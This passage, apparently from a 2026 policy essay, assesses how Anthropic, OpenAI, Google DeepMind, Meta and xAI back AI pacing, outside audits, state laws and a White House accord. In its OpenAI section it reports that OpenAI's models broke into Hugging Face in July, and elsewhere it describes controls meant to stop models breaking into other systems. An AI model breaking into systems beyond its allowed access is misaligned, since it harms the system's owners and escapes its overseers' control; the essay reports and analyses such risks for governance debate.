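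The most concerted attack came the day before the shares began trading. In a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, the signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. Distrust of Anthropic therefore extends well beyond one camp, and the signers can't all want the same remedy.

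Twelve days later, Amodei in effect replied in his November essay. He denied that his strategy is to rush to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous one, and said the aim is to set an example that market pressure makes other companies follow. He admitted that Anthropic had "made many mistakes", but thinks its record justifies the strategy. He added that if the company ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop", which is a condition of sorts, though only Anthropic would decide whether it had been met.

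Yoshua Bengio appealed to employees instead, in an 8 October piece titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Some had already left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the companies were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", and his colleague Jon Benton, who had quit shortly before, accused them of "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

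Bengio's advice conflicts with Amodei's claim that companies become more responsible to attract staff. If that claim is right, departures should hurt a careless company and push it to improve. But they would also remove the people most likely to object internally, and their replacements might care less. Coxon's resignation suggests that leaving probably does the most good when it is public and the person is hard to replace.

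### A disclosure that both sides can use

Nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic amended its share filing to say that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

People who trust Anthropic can read this as an honest warning that the company gave at some risk to itself. A company can face penalties for misleading investors, so a statement in a share filing is more credible than one in an essay. The warning also gave an argument to anyone who wanted to regulate the company. And a cautious policy ought to require acting on what future models will probably do, before there is proof.

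Sceptics can point out that the warning was also good news for buyers of the shares, because it showed that Anthropic expected its product to improve at record speed. Anthropic amended the filing only after METR's assessment had made the earlier wording look out of date. By referring to future models, the company also avoided conceding that its current ones, including two released the day before the amendment, had crossed the line.

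The filing alone doesn't show which of these readings is correct. It would have been evidence in Anthropic's favour if meeting the threshold had visibly forced the company to do something it would otherwise have avoided. The training delay came 20 days later, but Amodei said the aim was to meet "a higher standard of safety" and that no incident had prompted it.

### OpenAI

OpenAI paused work earlier than Anthropic, but it had a more pressing reason. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and suspended work on Astra, its next model, according to Holland & Knight. It accepted these delays before any rival did. But after such an attack, a company also has to find the fault and limit its legal exposure, so the pause is weaker evidence of a willingness to slow down than a pause without an accident would be.

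OpenAI's later conduct was mixed. On 29 September, it presented a range of more autonomous products at its developer conference. During Altman's speech there, *The New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. The same day, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". By mid-November, the company was selling a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

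By postponing the sale, OpenAI did what Karpf had faulted Amodei for not doing. But the delay doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful. The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and it could spend that money on chips just as it could spend money from a public sale. A company with large losses may also have financial reasons to wait.

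OpenAI has proposed perplexity as the measure for a common limit, but hasn't proposed a value. It has promised to admit independent evaluators. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown before Amodei's essay, according to Infobae, so the company wasn't merely following its rival. OpenAI hasn't yet named a speed it would accept, or slowed down again without an accident prompting it.

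### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Hassabis has proposed more than he has committed to doing. On 14 July he published his plan for a standards body funded by industry and supervised by the federal government. Developers would hand over frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. Testing would be voluntary at first and later compulsory for any model on sale in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories if it thought one necessary.

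Hassabis published this plan two months before Amodei's essay, and it was the only one from these three companies that gave anyone the power to slow development. According to Río Negro's *Google respaldó una pausa en la inteligencia artificial*, he also wanted companies to vet key staff, protect themselves better against espionage and reserve money for alignment research. Yet Google DeepMind could do all three now, and could accept outside evaluators as Anthropic has. Infobae noted in September that Hassabis had not committed his company to admitting them.

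Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has supported audits but not pacing. He posted that the White House accord was a "significant positive step" that should make people more confident that each company's technology "will work as intended" (reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). He, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had helped talk Trump out of creating a standards body like the one Hassabis wanted.

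Musk has done the least. He endorsed Amodei in three words and then said research was unlikely to slow. Days earlier, according to Infobae, he had dismissed Coxon's resignation as staged. In July he made his most concrete suggestion, that competitors review one another's models before release. Reviewers from a rival company would know what to look for, but they would have a commercial interest in finding faults. xAI has not said it will invite any.

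### Who supports binding law?

Companies reveal more about what they want when a legislature is about to vote, and Illinois Senate Bill 315 was an early test. The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 in May and became law later that year. The law requires developers with revenue over $500 million to publish safety plans, hire outside auditors and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives may be in immediate danger. These requirements take effect on 1 January 2027.

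OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. An article reposted by SoylentNews suggests that the two companies could easily meet requirements that might burden smaller firms. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said the bill mirrored tests that leading companies already ran voluntarily. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, complained that audits were an "expensive requirement" for firms without lawyers, but most such start-ups earn far less than $500 million. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, opposed the bill because it "would force companies to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors". Google may not agree with everything its trade groups say, but membership lets it benefit from their opposition without speaking up.

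A company gives up little by supporting a law it already obeys, so the Massachusetts bill is more informative. On 23 July the state's senate passed an economic development package that included rules for AI (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*, 2026). The proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI objected, as Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. Its preference for one national standard is reasonable, since 50 sets of rules would waste effort, but Congress had passed none. Anthropic broke with Google and OpenAI over the bill, which favours the view that it wants outside checks for their own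 sake.

Anthropic's federal lobbying looked worse. In September it sent a draft bill to a few congressional offices, and the draft leaked. The bill would have overridden some state AI safety laws. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, but only if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. He promised to make the states' role clearer. Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company opens negotiations by asking for what it wants, so a weak opening draft shows what it would settle for.

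That is a fair objection, though Anthropic's wider record on state law is better than the draft suggests. In June 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. His November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, says a federal bill should primarily be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Either the criticism changed the company's position, or the draft never fully expressed it. OpenAI has also shifted, dropping its opposition to California safety bills in September, according to AI Central.

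None of the enacted laws limits how fast companies can develop AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the legislation in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Lieu's bill in Congress would go a little further by requiring developers to have a formal plan for responding to incidents, with responses that could range from slowing down to a complete shutdown.

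Applying the five tests to each company gives this record:

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost before others act** | Six-week training delay, 14-day wait | Two-week halt after an accident | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| **Rate or trigger** | Fixed waits, but no stated standard for ending the delay | A measure without a value | Tests before release, no speed | None | None |
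| **Outside checking** | METR inside since October | Promised | Proposed a standards body | Agreed to an outside auditor | Agreed to an outside auditor |
| **A condition that can be met** | Will slow if others verifiably do, but hasn't said how many | Wants joint limits, not yet defined | Slowdown if a new body calls for one | None | None |
| **Binding rules** | Supports them, though its draft bill was weak | Backed Illinois, objected in Massachusetts | Wants compulsory tests, but its trade group fought Illinois | Preferred a light touch | Preferred a light touch |

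*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds many proposals without clear rules. The table also shows every company except Anthropic doing better on what it has proposed than on what it has already given up, and even Anthropic has given up only a few weeks.

### The White House accord

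On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Huang. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord takes up one page, most of which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. Each company is to set up four layers of controls:

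1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are supposed to stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes the same check.
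4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it, and Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and how it is tested.

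The accord doesn't limit the pace of development. If monitoring a new model revealed something alarming, the company would have to fix the problem but wouldn't have to delay training its next model. Amodei has written that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his own. Both include outside evaluation, but the accord leaves out his proposals for employee-like access and limits on speed.

AI Central argues that the accord asks for less than any signatory had publicly demanded. This is true of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not of Meta or Nvidia, whose chiefs had always wanted light regulation. When he signed, Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, as he had urged them to.

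The text supports Sacks. It says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", while the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had asked Washington to help because no company could safely slow down alone. Since then, the Federal Trade Commission's investigation has put some pressure on the companies, but it doesn't concern the speed of research. Trump has also said that he might create a ten-member committee on AI safety, without naming members or saying what it could do.

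### An invitation without an answer

State legislators had asked more of the companies almost four weeks earlier. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to "immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The five signers had sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California. They wanted the companies to negotiate the framework together, let third parties verify it, and keep to it until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities. They did not want it to replace legislation, but they turned to the companies because, they said, AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

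No company appears to have answered the legislators publicly. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) included no reply from any of them. Amodei's essay came out nine days after the statement and shares its main ideas of common limits and outside verification, but he wanted governments to support the coordination. OpenAI later said it was discussing safety with Anthropic and Google, and at the end of November its leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to capability. These are steps toward what the legislators wanted, but the companies have not announced a joint framework, a timetable for one or a verifier.

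The sponsors of three state safety laws invited AI companies to coordinate, and the companies have not responded. Antitrust law partly excuses their silence, since state legislators can't exempt them from federal law. But it doesn't stop a company from saying what limit it would accept, or from publishing the terms on which it would join a lawful agreement. The silence is therefore hard to explain by antitrust risk alone, and it supports the critics' case, though less than an outright refusal would.
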